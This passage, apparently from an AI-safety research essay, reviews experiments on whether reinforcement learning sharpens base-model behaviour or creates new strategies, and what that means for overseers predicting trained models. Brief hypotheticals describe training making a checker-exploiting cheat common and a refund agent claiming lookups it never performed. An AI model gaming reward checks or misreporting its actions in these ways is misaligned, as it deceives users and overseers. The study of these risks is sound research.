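To correct accumulated error, a reviewer needs to find the step where the run first went wrong and, if the later actions can be undone, send the agent back to it. Corrections also help in training. In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026), agents trained on a teacher's corrections of their own mistakes were the best at rescuing runs that had already gone wrong.

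Reviewing a new combination of steps takes more expertise, because the reviewer has to work out what the completed steps make possible together. Asking the agent for a full plan in advance helps only partly, because the agent chooses later steps after seeing the results of earlier ones. A reviewer could instead stop the agent before any action that can't be undone, such as a payment or a deletion, and examine everything it has done so far.

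## Experiments in which reinforcement learning only reweights what the base model can do

To find out whether reinforcement learning gives a model new strategies, researchers compare the model before and after training. A higher score after training doesn't settle the question, because the model may be solving problems it never could before, or it may be solving problems more reliably that it used to solve only occasionally. Giving both versions many attempts at each problem helps distinguish these two cases.

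### Comparing models over many attempts

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 5% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of its attempts and never solves B.

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks about 13 times better with one attempt per problem, but with 256 attempts it solves only half the problems while the base model solves nearly all of them. Training has concentrated probability on solutions the base model could already produce, which is called sharpening. If training had taught the model to solve new problems, the trained model would stay ahead with many attempts.

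In practice, researchers draw n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k answers would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%.

Pass@k comparisons need a realistic number of attempts, because even random tokens would eventually produce a solution. Pass@k also measures only whether a problem is solved, so it shows no difference if the base model solves a problem in the ordinary way and the trained model solves it in a way nobody has seen before.

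### The crossing curves

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for three kinds of task. Most of the reinforcement-trained models used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

| Task | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
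| Mathematics | Base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six, from school word problems to the AIME competition |
| Programming | Two tuned models (7 and 14 billion parameters) | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test whose answers are hard to guess, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version at k = 128. The programming and image tests showed the same pattern.

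Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems, without a KL penalty, and tested it along the way:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
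| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The choice of algorithm made little difference. Six algorithms raised pass@1 on the held-out problems to between 23.8% and 28.1%, and their final pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%. Adding a weak KL penalty to GRPO barely changed pass@1 but made pass@128 much lower, which fits the earlier point that the penalty does little to preserve a model's variety.

The trained models mostly solved problems that the starting models also solved. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model missed.

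The mathematics tests check only the final answer, so lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved in under 5% of its attempts. On the school word problems, the base model and the trained model each solved 25 such problems. The base model gave at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning. Of the hard problems that remained, the base model had a valid solution to five out of six, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model to four out of six. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a guess almost never passes every unit test.

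To check whether the trained model's reasoning was unusual, they measured its perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a low value means the base model predicts the text well. Each model answered two AIME problems 16 times each. The perplexities of the trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's answers, so the trained model's answers were typical of what the base model writes.

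This evidence is weaker than the curves because it covers only two problems and because a new idea that takes a few words to state would barely change a solution's perplexity. Suppose a 1,000-token solution follows the base model's habits except at three points, where it each time uses a token that the base model gives a probability of one in 1,000. Those three choices make the whole solution about a billion times less likely but raise its perplexity by only 2%.

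Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had imitated DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k. The small model was therefore capable of better reasoning, but hadn't learned it from its own attempts. This also shows how imitation training can teach a model strategies that are missing from human text, because another model may have written the examples.

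In a 2025 NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues reported the same conclusion from a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, then a near-frontier reasoning model. They also said that open research on RLVR might not yet have produced an "AlphaGo moment" like move 37 for language models.

### Later tests of the crossover

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a test on Qwen3-14B whose results are consistent with reweighting. After 200 steps of training, pass@1 on 30 mathematics problems rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. That fall is a difference of one problem, 19 solved instead of 20, so it could easily be chance. The more relevant result is that the ten problems the starting model had failed in 64 attempts all remained unsolved. Verma cancelled a longer training run because of this result, but notes that 30 problems is a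 small sample and that other recipes for prolonged training might do better.

In a much larger statistical study, *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) re-examined nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. The curves of those four did cross, which supports part of the original finding, but none of the crossings in the whole set remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Limits on answer length also distort the comparison. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 31% of its answers, compared with 12% for its trained version.

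Yang then raised the limit to about 32,000 tokens and tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting model when given many attempts. Of the two with 7 billion, one went from 5.3 points ahead with one attempt to 0.8 ahead with 128, and the other went from 3.7 points ahead to 0.1 behind. So it is doubtful that reinforcement learning generally reduces the number of problems a model can solve. There is better evidence that most of its advantage disappears over many attempts.

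In the most controlled comparison, Yang trained one small base model in different ways and tested the resulting models on 3,000 problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at the hard ones. Four models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, began to solve fewer problems than the base model at around 200 attempts, and at 4,096 they still solved 10 to 17 fewer. A model trained to imitate reference solutions solved 24 more than the base model.

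### Matching the gains without training

If reinforcement learning mostly moves probability toward solutions that a base model already produces, a better way of sampling from the base model should give similar gains. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power (4 in their case) and rescales the results to add up to 1. An answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

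Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose a model has three solutions to a geometry problem. One opens with a diagram and has a 40% probability, and the other two open with algebra and have a 30% probability each. At a temperature of ¼, the model opens with algebra 84% of the time, because the probabilities of the two algebraic solutions are added together when it picks the opening. Power sampling compares complete solutions, so it picks the one with the diagram 61% of the time.

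Nobody can list every possible answer to rescale the probabilities exactly, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program writes part of an answer, goes back to a random point, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version mainly by comparing how probable the base model finds the two. It then extends the answer and repeats the process. It uses no training and no checker, but needs about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. These are the single-answer scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

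| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, lowering the temperature alone recovered about two thirds of GRPO's gain, and power sampling recovered nearly nine tenths. Over many attempts, power sampling also kept the base model's variety, which GRPO lost.

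*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that practical power samplers don't reach their target distribution. A simpler program that periodically kept the most probable partial answers achieved most of the same gains. This undermines the theory behind power sampling, but not the conclusion that good answers are often ones to which the base model already assigns high probability.

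Power sampling helps less on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of the base model Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems, but power sampling produced no consistent gain. On the easier MATH-500, power sampling helped but stayed roughly 8 to 12 points behind the trained models.

The researchers then let the base model write the AIME answers, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing these tokens, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% alone. Verma similarly found that in Qwen3-14B, the 5% of tokens where the starting model was most uncertain accounted for half of the total change in probabilities.

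Reinforcement learning had therefore taught the model a small number of well-placed choices, and the base model could generate most of the rest of the answer. But each token taken from the RL-trained model affects all the text after it, and with these tokens the base model's answers became nearly twice as long. An overseer who compared the two models one token at a time would see close agreement and could still be surprised by the complete answers.

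### Why training loses rare solutions

RLVR is usually on-policy, meaning it learns only from answers that the current model writes, so it can't reinforce a rare solution until one turns up in a sample. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) calculates that if each answer has a 1% chance of containing such a solution, a group of eight answers will miss it 92.3% of the time. If the chance is 0.2%, the group will miss it 98.4% of the time.

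When all eight answers to a problem fail, each score equals the group's average, so the problem provides no training signal for GRPO. Successes on other problems still change the model's weights. Zhou argues that these updates can make a rare correct solution even less likely before training samples it. The ideal policy under a KL penalty would keep such solutions, so their disappearance comes from learning from small samples.

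The same thing can happen to two correct methods for one problem. If the common method has a probability of 20% and the rare one 0.5%, a group of eight samples includes the common one 83% of the time and the rare one 4% of the time. Training therefore reinforces the common method sooner and more often, which soon leaves little probability for the rare one.

Yue and colleagues add that language offers far more possible moves than Go. A language model can find rewards only because pretraining steers it toward sensible text. Outputs far from that text are usually nonsense and fail, so training pushes the model back toward what it already tended to write.

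How often a base model solves a problem is not enough to predict how training will affect its performance on that problem. Yang found that performance on hard problems improved on average and that the losses came from 2–3% of problems. One starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On the problems it lost, the trained model usually kept repeating one wrong answer, which in half the cases was also the starting model's most common mistake.

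Sharpening also depends partly on what developers reward. The usual reward encourages it. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that raising a success rate from 90% to 100% increases the reward as much as raising it from zero to 10%, and is usually much easier for a language model. They show that a developer can reward pass@k instead by multiplying the reward for each success by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, where p is the success rate the problem should have after training. With k = 4, a success counts 729 times as much at p = 10% as at p = 90%.

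### How a rare strategy becomes routine

If these findings hold generally, they support the typicality argument in one respect. A trained model would use only strategies that its base model already produced at a detectable rate, so an overseer could look for them in advance by drawing thousands of samples from the base model. Few of these strategies would be novel, at least where the base model imitates people well.

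Solutions that the base model can already produce could still be unforeseen. As with Byrnes's theorem, training can make a result common that used to turn up once in 1,000 answers. An overseer who read 100 answers from the base model had less than a 10% chance of seeing that result, so the trained model now behaves in a way that the overseer has probably never seen.

Training also finds some rare strategies much more easily than others. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, each step used 128 problems with eight answers each, or 1,024 answers. Over 450 steps, each of the 2,000 training problems would come up about 29 times and receive about 230 answers. If a correct solution to one problem has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each answer, it has only about a 21% chance of ever appearing during training. But a trick that works on every problem, such as exploiting a flaw in the program that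 checks answers, would appear about once per step at the same probability. On-policy training can thus miss a rare, valid proof while making an equally rare way of cheating common.

### Small models and exam questions

Most of these experiments used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and trained them fairly briefly. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps and left open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base can do. The order of training may also matter. According to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning sharpened a model that had already imitated solutions to the same questions, but raised pass@32 when it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint.

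The sampling settings also hide part of the base model's distribution. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least probable tokens at each step, which together held roughly 5% of the probability. Failing a problem 1,024 times under these settings doesn't show that the model has no chance of solving it, or even that its chance is much lower than one in 1,024.

The tasks in these experiments leave little room for new strategies. They are mostly exam-style questions with known answers, which a model answers in a single response without using tools or interacting with an environment. People wrote these questions to be solved by familiar methods, and as the theory predicts, rewarding correct answers does little to favour a strange method when an ordinary one also works. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction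 with an environment might produce strategies the base model can't. Even in ordinary RLVR, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, while others stopped being solvable.

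## Experiments in which reinforcement learning produces new strategies

Nobody can list everything that a model such as Qwen2.5 saw in pretraining, so when it does something unusual after reinforcement learning, it is hard to tell whether that training created the behaviour or only made it more common. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a model only on a small language they invented.

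### A language with known rules

The language has 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one to three different strings, each two to six letters long. No two letters share a string, so a string always contracts back into the same letter. The researchers pretrained a small network on random chains of expansions and contractions. The chains had no goal, and each line applied only one expansion or contraction.

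For reinforcement learning, the researchers expanded a single letter several times and gave the model the resulting word, which it had to contract back to the original letter. Suppose b can expand into dff, c into ae, and a into bc. The model could then reduce dffae to a in several ways:

| Method | Words written |
|---|---|
| One rule per line | dffae → bae → bc → a |
| With a macro | dffae → bae → a |
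| With a parallel contraction | dffae → bc → a |

The step from bae to a is one of the paper's examples of a macro. Contracting ae gives bc, and contracting bc gives a. The macro does both without writing bc. The parallel contraction replaces dff and ae, two separate parts of the word, at the same time. Pretraining included neither kind of shortcut.

Shortcuts were useful because the model could write only 256 tokens. At the first of five difficulty levels, a solution with one rule per line just fits. At the second level, the shortest such solution is one line too long, and each later level adds another line.

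An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format and ended with the right letter, and 0 otherwise. The reward didn't depend on whether the lines obeyed the rules, so a model could also earn it by breaking them, for example by dropping a letter. Because the researchers knew every rule, they could classify each line as a single step, a macro, a parallel contraction or an invalid rewrite, which nobody can do as exactly for reasoning in English.

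The researchers tested the base model on 16 new problems at each level:

| Level | Base model, 64 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 12.5% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 0% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 11.25% | 13.75% | 17.5% |

After reinforcement learning on only the first three levels, the model reliably solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. The base model had failed all 32,768 attempts at those two levels. If its average chance of success per attempt had been even one in 10,000, it would have had a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Its chance may not have been zero, but nobody would have found these solutions by sampling from it an ordinary number of times.

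### From single steps to shortcuts

At first, training mostly made the model better at single steps. Macros began to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions became common later. By the end, the model had already used most of the macros in its answers at an earlier checkpoint, so it had built up a stock of methods rather than finding new ones by luck each time. An overseer who examined the model at iteration 4,000 would have seen little sign of these methods.

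The easier problems probably helped the model start learning. The base model could already solve some of the first-level problems, which made up 60% of the training set. Once a shortcut became common on easy problems, the model could also try it on harder ones. Reinforcement learning could therefore build on its own progress, as a search program does.

The researchers also tried rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model only on its own successful answers. Performance improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it fell furthest behind on the hardest problems. This method also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid.

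For example, suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and two succeed. An invalid rewrite appears in one of the successes and both failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy the whole successful answer, including the invalid rewrite. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm the researchers used, compares successes with failures. It makes the rewrite less likely because the rewrite appears in half of the successes but all of the failures. Learning from failures therefore helped the model find valid shortcuts, and a method that only imitates successes can't learn from failures.

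### Shortcuts in a larger model

Abdulsalam and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B, a model about 100 times larger, on simplifying Boolean circuits, which combine true and false values through a series of gates. They replaced the gates' names with meaningless tokens and fine-tuned the model to remove one gate at a time. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, with a limit of 128 tokens.

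One of the shortcuts simplifies A xor (B xor B) to A. "Xor" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so B xor B is always false, and A xor false is A. The fine-tuned model would normally have written these as two steps.

Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty. The researchers checked every step and found no success that depended on an invalid one. They also counted how often the model correctly applied each kind of shortcut on new circuits:

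| Simplification | Required during training | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X xor (Y xor Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y xor not-Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y xor Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The first three remove an expression that always has the same value, so the model had learned something more general than the two shortcuts it needed in training. The model never used the last one, which works differently.

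This result is harder to interpret than the one with the invented language because Qwen3-4B had very likely seen all four identities in ordinary notation during pretraining, and fine-tuning taught it what the disguised gates did. Reinforcement learning may have helped it connect the identities to the disguised gates.

### Rare successes and lucky answers

The sharpening experiments mostly used GRPO, which tends to lose solutions that the model seldom produces. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents MaxRL, which gives these solutions more weight by dividing each problem's update by the number of successful attempts instead of the total number of attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets about 13 times as much weight as one it solves 90% of the time, compared with about three times as much under GRPO.

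The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 1,000 steps with each method and then gave every model 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME. The base model solved 23. The GRPO model also solved 23, gaining one problem and losing another. The MaxRL model solved 27, including every problem that either of the others solved and three that neither solved.

On those three problems, the MaxRL model gave 15 correct answers in 12,288 attempts. These answers were much less probable under the base model than 15 wrong answers that the base model had written. The researchers take this as a sign of abilities beyond the base model's. The comparison is weak, because a model normally gives high probability to its own text. The correct answers could also be luck, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 12,288 random guesses would include about 12 correct ones. The other two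 models got none right in as many attempts, which counts against luck, but only a check of the reasoning could rule it out.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, ran such a check on a different pair of models, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with the DAPO recipe. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, which can greatly change the result. For example, if a base model gets the right answer in 2% of attempts, but only one in 20 of those answers has valid reasoning, its pass@256 is 99% if only the answer counts and 23% if the reasoning counts too.

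By the usual measure, which checks only the final answer, the base model caught up with the trained one, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was less clear on two easier tests, MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model soon found valid solutions too. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* extends the claim to programming.

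A smaller language model judged the reasoning behind each answer several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. They call this reliance on a model a key limitation. The judge had learned from DeepSeek-R1, so it could be biased towards reasoning in that style. Yue and colleagues had also read some of their base models' rare successes and found valid reasoning behind most of them, so lucky answers can't explain every case in which the curves cross. Even if the judge's verdicts were right, this result shows only that training made valid reasoning more common, not that the reasoning used a new strategy.

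### Partial credit

Rewarding partial progress can help a model that seldom succeeds. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to produce a particular film quotation, which it initially did in 0.48% of samples. Rewarding only the exact quotation raised the rate to 10%. Rewarding answers for closeness to the quotation, measured by the number of small edits needed to match it, raised the rate to nearly 50%.

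They also tried a single AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0.

One problem was to count the pairs of integers x and y from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, and both are zero when x = y = 0, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved this problem in 4% of attempts. Training that rewarded only the correct answer raised its success rate to 10%. Training that also gave partial credit for reaching any of five key parts of the solution raised it to 92%. Some of the model's solutions combined these parts differently from the reference solution.

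Clay and colleagues' successful cases don't establish their conclusion that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach a model behaviour it had almost no chance of producing before. A behaviour with a probability of 0.48% has a 99% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples, so sampling from the base model would almost certainly have revealed it. In another test, they trained the model to avoid the correct answer to the AIME problem until its success rate was 0%. Partial credit then taught it many of the intermediate steps, but it still never gave the correct answer.

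Partial credit can also make the outcome easier to foresee. Someone had to know the quotation to measure how close an answer was to it, and someone had to know the five parts of the solution to reward them. Other rewards give partial credit without anyone knowing what solution training will produce. For instance, a developer can reward a program for running faster without knowing what the fastest program looks like.

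### Why some experiments find only sharpening

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the starting model can do. If the model already produces complete solutions often enough for training to sample them, training mostly makes them more common. If it has learned all the parts of a solution but rarely combines them, training can teach it to combine them. If it hasn't learned some of the parts, it probably needs to learn them another way first.

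Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model functions that change strings of letters, but didn't show it how to apply one function to the result of another. For example, one function might move the first letter of a word to the end, and another might replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet. Applying both in that order turns "cab" into "abc" and then "bcd". The model learned to combine functions during reinforcement learning and could then do so in new cases. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that a large pretrained model may already have known how to combine functions in general.

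Reinforcement learning doesn't always teach a model to combine parts it already knows. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar task that requires applying four functions in a row. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. When the model first imitated some examples of combined functions, its accuracy rose to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. Qu likewise found that small models that had mastered every part could fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training.

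The content and order of a model's pretraining data therefore matter. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared two pretraining sets with about the same proportion of contractions. The contractions often came several in a row in one set and were more scattered in the other. Shortcuts emerged much more strongly in the model pretrained on the first set. The model pretrained on the second did little better than one pretrained on fewer contractions.

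The experiments also differ in how long they trained their models. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, suggested that earlier studies had trained too briefly, and often on a single subject, for models to explore properly. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, *ProRL* argues that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that the base model couldn't, even with extensive sampling. Wen and colleagues say it found new reasoning patterns but also some loss in pass@k. In the invented-language experiment, shortcuts became common only after thousands of iterations, whereas Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps. The models and batches differ, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but a short experiment could easily end before anything new appears.

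Longer training doesn't guarantee new abilities. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41%. The researchers also looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but that its trained version got right. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

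The choice of task may matter more than the length of training. In most of the sharpening experiments, a model can answer the exam questions with ordinary methods. But in the experiments by Abdulsalam and colleagues, token limits ruled out the ordinary solutions to the harder problems, so only shortcuts could earn a reward.

Experiments on hard tasks also show that rewarding correct answers does more than make a model more confident in the answers it already favors. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) rewarded some models for correct answers and others for answers to which the starting model assigned high probability. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy peaked at 63.5% when it was rewarded for probable answers, then fell to 19.6%, partly because very short answers tend to be the most probable. When it was rewarded for correct answers, its accuracy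 reached 66.9% and did not collapse. On harder competition problems with a larger model, rewarding correct answers was consistently better, and methods that shift sampling toward the model's more probable answers without training it did worse than ordinary sampling.

### New combinations and new parts

These experiments provide good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new combinations of things a model already knows. The shortcuts and the string functions are two examples, and *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports another from Countdown, a game in which the player combines a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with new structures, apparently by reusing solutions to smaller parts of the problem.

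There is no comparable evidence that reinforcement learning produces wholly new parts. *OMEGA* (2025) tested models on mathematics problems that required a different kind of strategy from the problems in training, and in most cases accuracy stayed near zero. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that models could combine programming skills they had learned separately, but scored near zero when a task required a qualitatively different solution.

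In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) created arithmetic puzzles with disguised numbers. Some were easiest to solve by working forwards from the starting number and others by working backwards from the result, so a model that knew only one method would benefit from finding the other. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on one method or both, then applied reinforcement learning with harder puzzles. Models that knew both methods learned which to use for each puzzle and got at least 95% right. Those that knew only one levelled off at about 50% or 60%, and none discovered the other. Training lasted at most 1,000 steps, with a KL penalty coefficient 50 times as large as in the experiment with the invented language, so longer training or a smaller penalty might have produced a different result.

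Being limited to new combinations of familiar steps is only partly reassuring, because those steps can add up to a plan that nobody has tried. Every new computer program, for instance, combines a small set of basic instructions.

However, none of the strategies in these experiments is known to be new to humanity. The Boolean simplifications are standard identities, and people had already solved the competition problems. Anyone who knew the rules of the invented language could work out that bae contracts to a. The shortcuts were new only compared with what the model had seen or could readily produce.

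That is still enough to make one way of predicting a trained model's behaviour fail. An overseer who drew 1,024 answers to each problem from the base model would have seen no solutions at the two hardest levels, so the samples would not have shown how the trained model would solve them. Someone who instead looked at the reward and the 256-token limit could have guessed that the model would learn to skip steps.

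## How much reinforcement learning goes into frontier models

How long a model trains with reinforcement learning may affect whether it finds new strategies or only sharpens old ones. Companies publish little about how much of this training their commercial models receive, so the available evidence is limited to a few disclosures and some outside estimates.

### Disclosures and estimates

*How far can reasoning models scale*, by the research group Epoch AI, collects figures for early reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that DeepSeek disclosed. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, described Grok 4's training when it released the model. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports a disclosure by Cursor, which makes programming tools.

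| Released | Model | Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | Disclosure, cited by Khatri and colleagues |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1% | Estimate by Epoch AI from disclosed chip-hours |
| April 2025 | Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% | Estimate by Epoch AI from disclosed training details |
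| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | Unknown, but 10 times as much compute as o1 | Disclosure, in a chart |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | "At pretraining scale" | Disclosure by xAI |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10%, counting all post-training | Disclosure by DeepSeek |
| 2026 | Cursor's Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Disclosure, reported by Digital Applied |

DeepSeek used 100,000 H800 chip-hours to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At their full theoretical speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would have performed about 3.6 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates 6 × 10²³ for DeepSeek-R1. The two figures are hard to reconcile, although both could be right because R1 had its own training run. I put more weight on DeepSeek's own count than on an outside estimate.

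In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning. He wrote that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were hurrying to spend hundreds of millions or billions. In June, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described this spending as small compared with pretraining.

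A month later xAI announced that it had used its cluster of 200,000 chips to run Grok 4's reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale." This suggests that reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining, but xAI gave no number. According to R&D World, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba also claimed that Grok 4 used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as any rival model, though xAI had no obvious way of knowing how much its rivals had used.

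Kourabi and Patel (2026) say in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model. If this outside account is right, the large differences between those models came from later training. Digital Applied says that post-training now uses more compute than pretraining at the leading companies. Cursor's disclosure doesn't establish that, because Composer is a specialised programming model, and a ratio above 100% may partly reflect a base model that took little compute to pretrain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't seem to have published a comparable figure for any of their current models.

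### Few bits of feedback, but about strategy

Even an exact figure for reinforcement learning's share of training would be a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. One reason is that the share depends on whether it is measured in chip-hours or in arithmetic operations. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their theoretical speed in pretraining but 5–20% in reinforcement learning, where most of the time goes to generating answers. At the midpoints of those ranges, a developer who divides chip-hours equally between the two does a third of the arithmetic in reinforcement learning.

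A bigger problem is that reinforcement learning gets much less information than pretraining from the same compute. If a model reads a 10,000-token document with an average loss of 1 nat per token, the document contains about 14,400 bits that the model couldn't predict. If the model instead writes a 10,000-token answer and a program marks it right or wrong, the mark carries at most one bit, or 0.08 bits on average if only one answer in 100 is right. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* and estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

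Even so, reinforcement learning can matter, because most of the bits in a document concern names, dates and choices of words, while a reward depends on whether the whole approach worked. Suppose a model that handles refunds usually looks up the customer's order, but one time in 1,024 it only writes that it has done so. Making it usually skip the lookup and write that it did it takes about 10 bits. Tens of thousands of rewarded conversations could easily supply them, and the model's English and its knowledge of the refund rules would hardly change.

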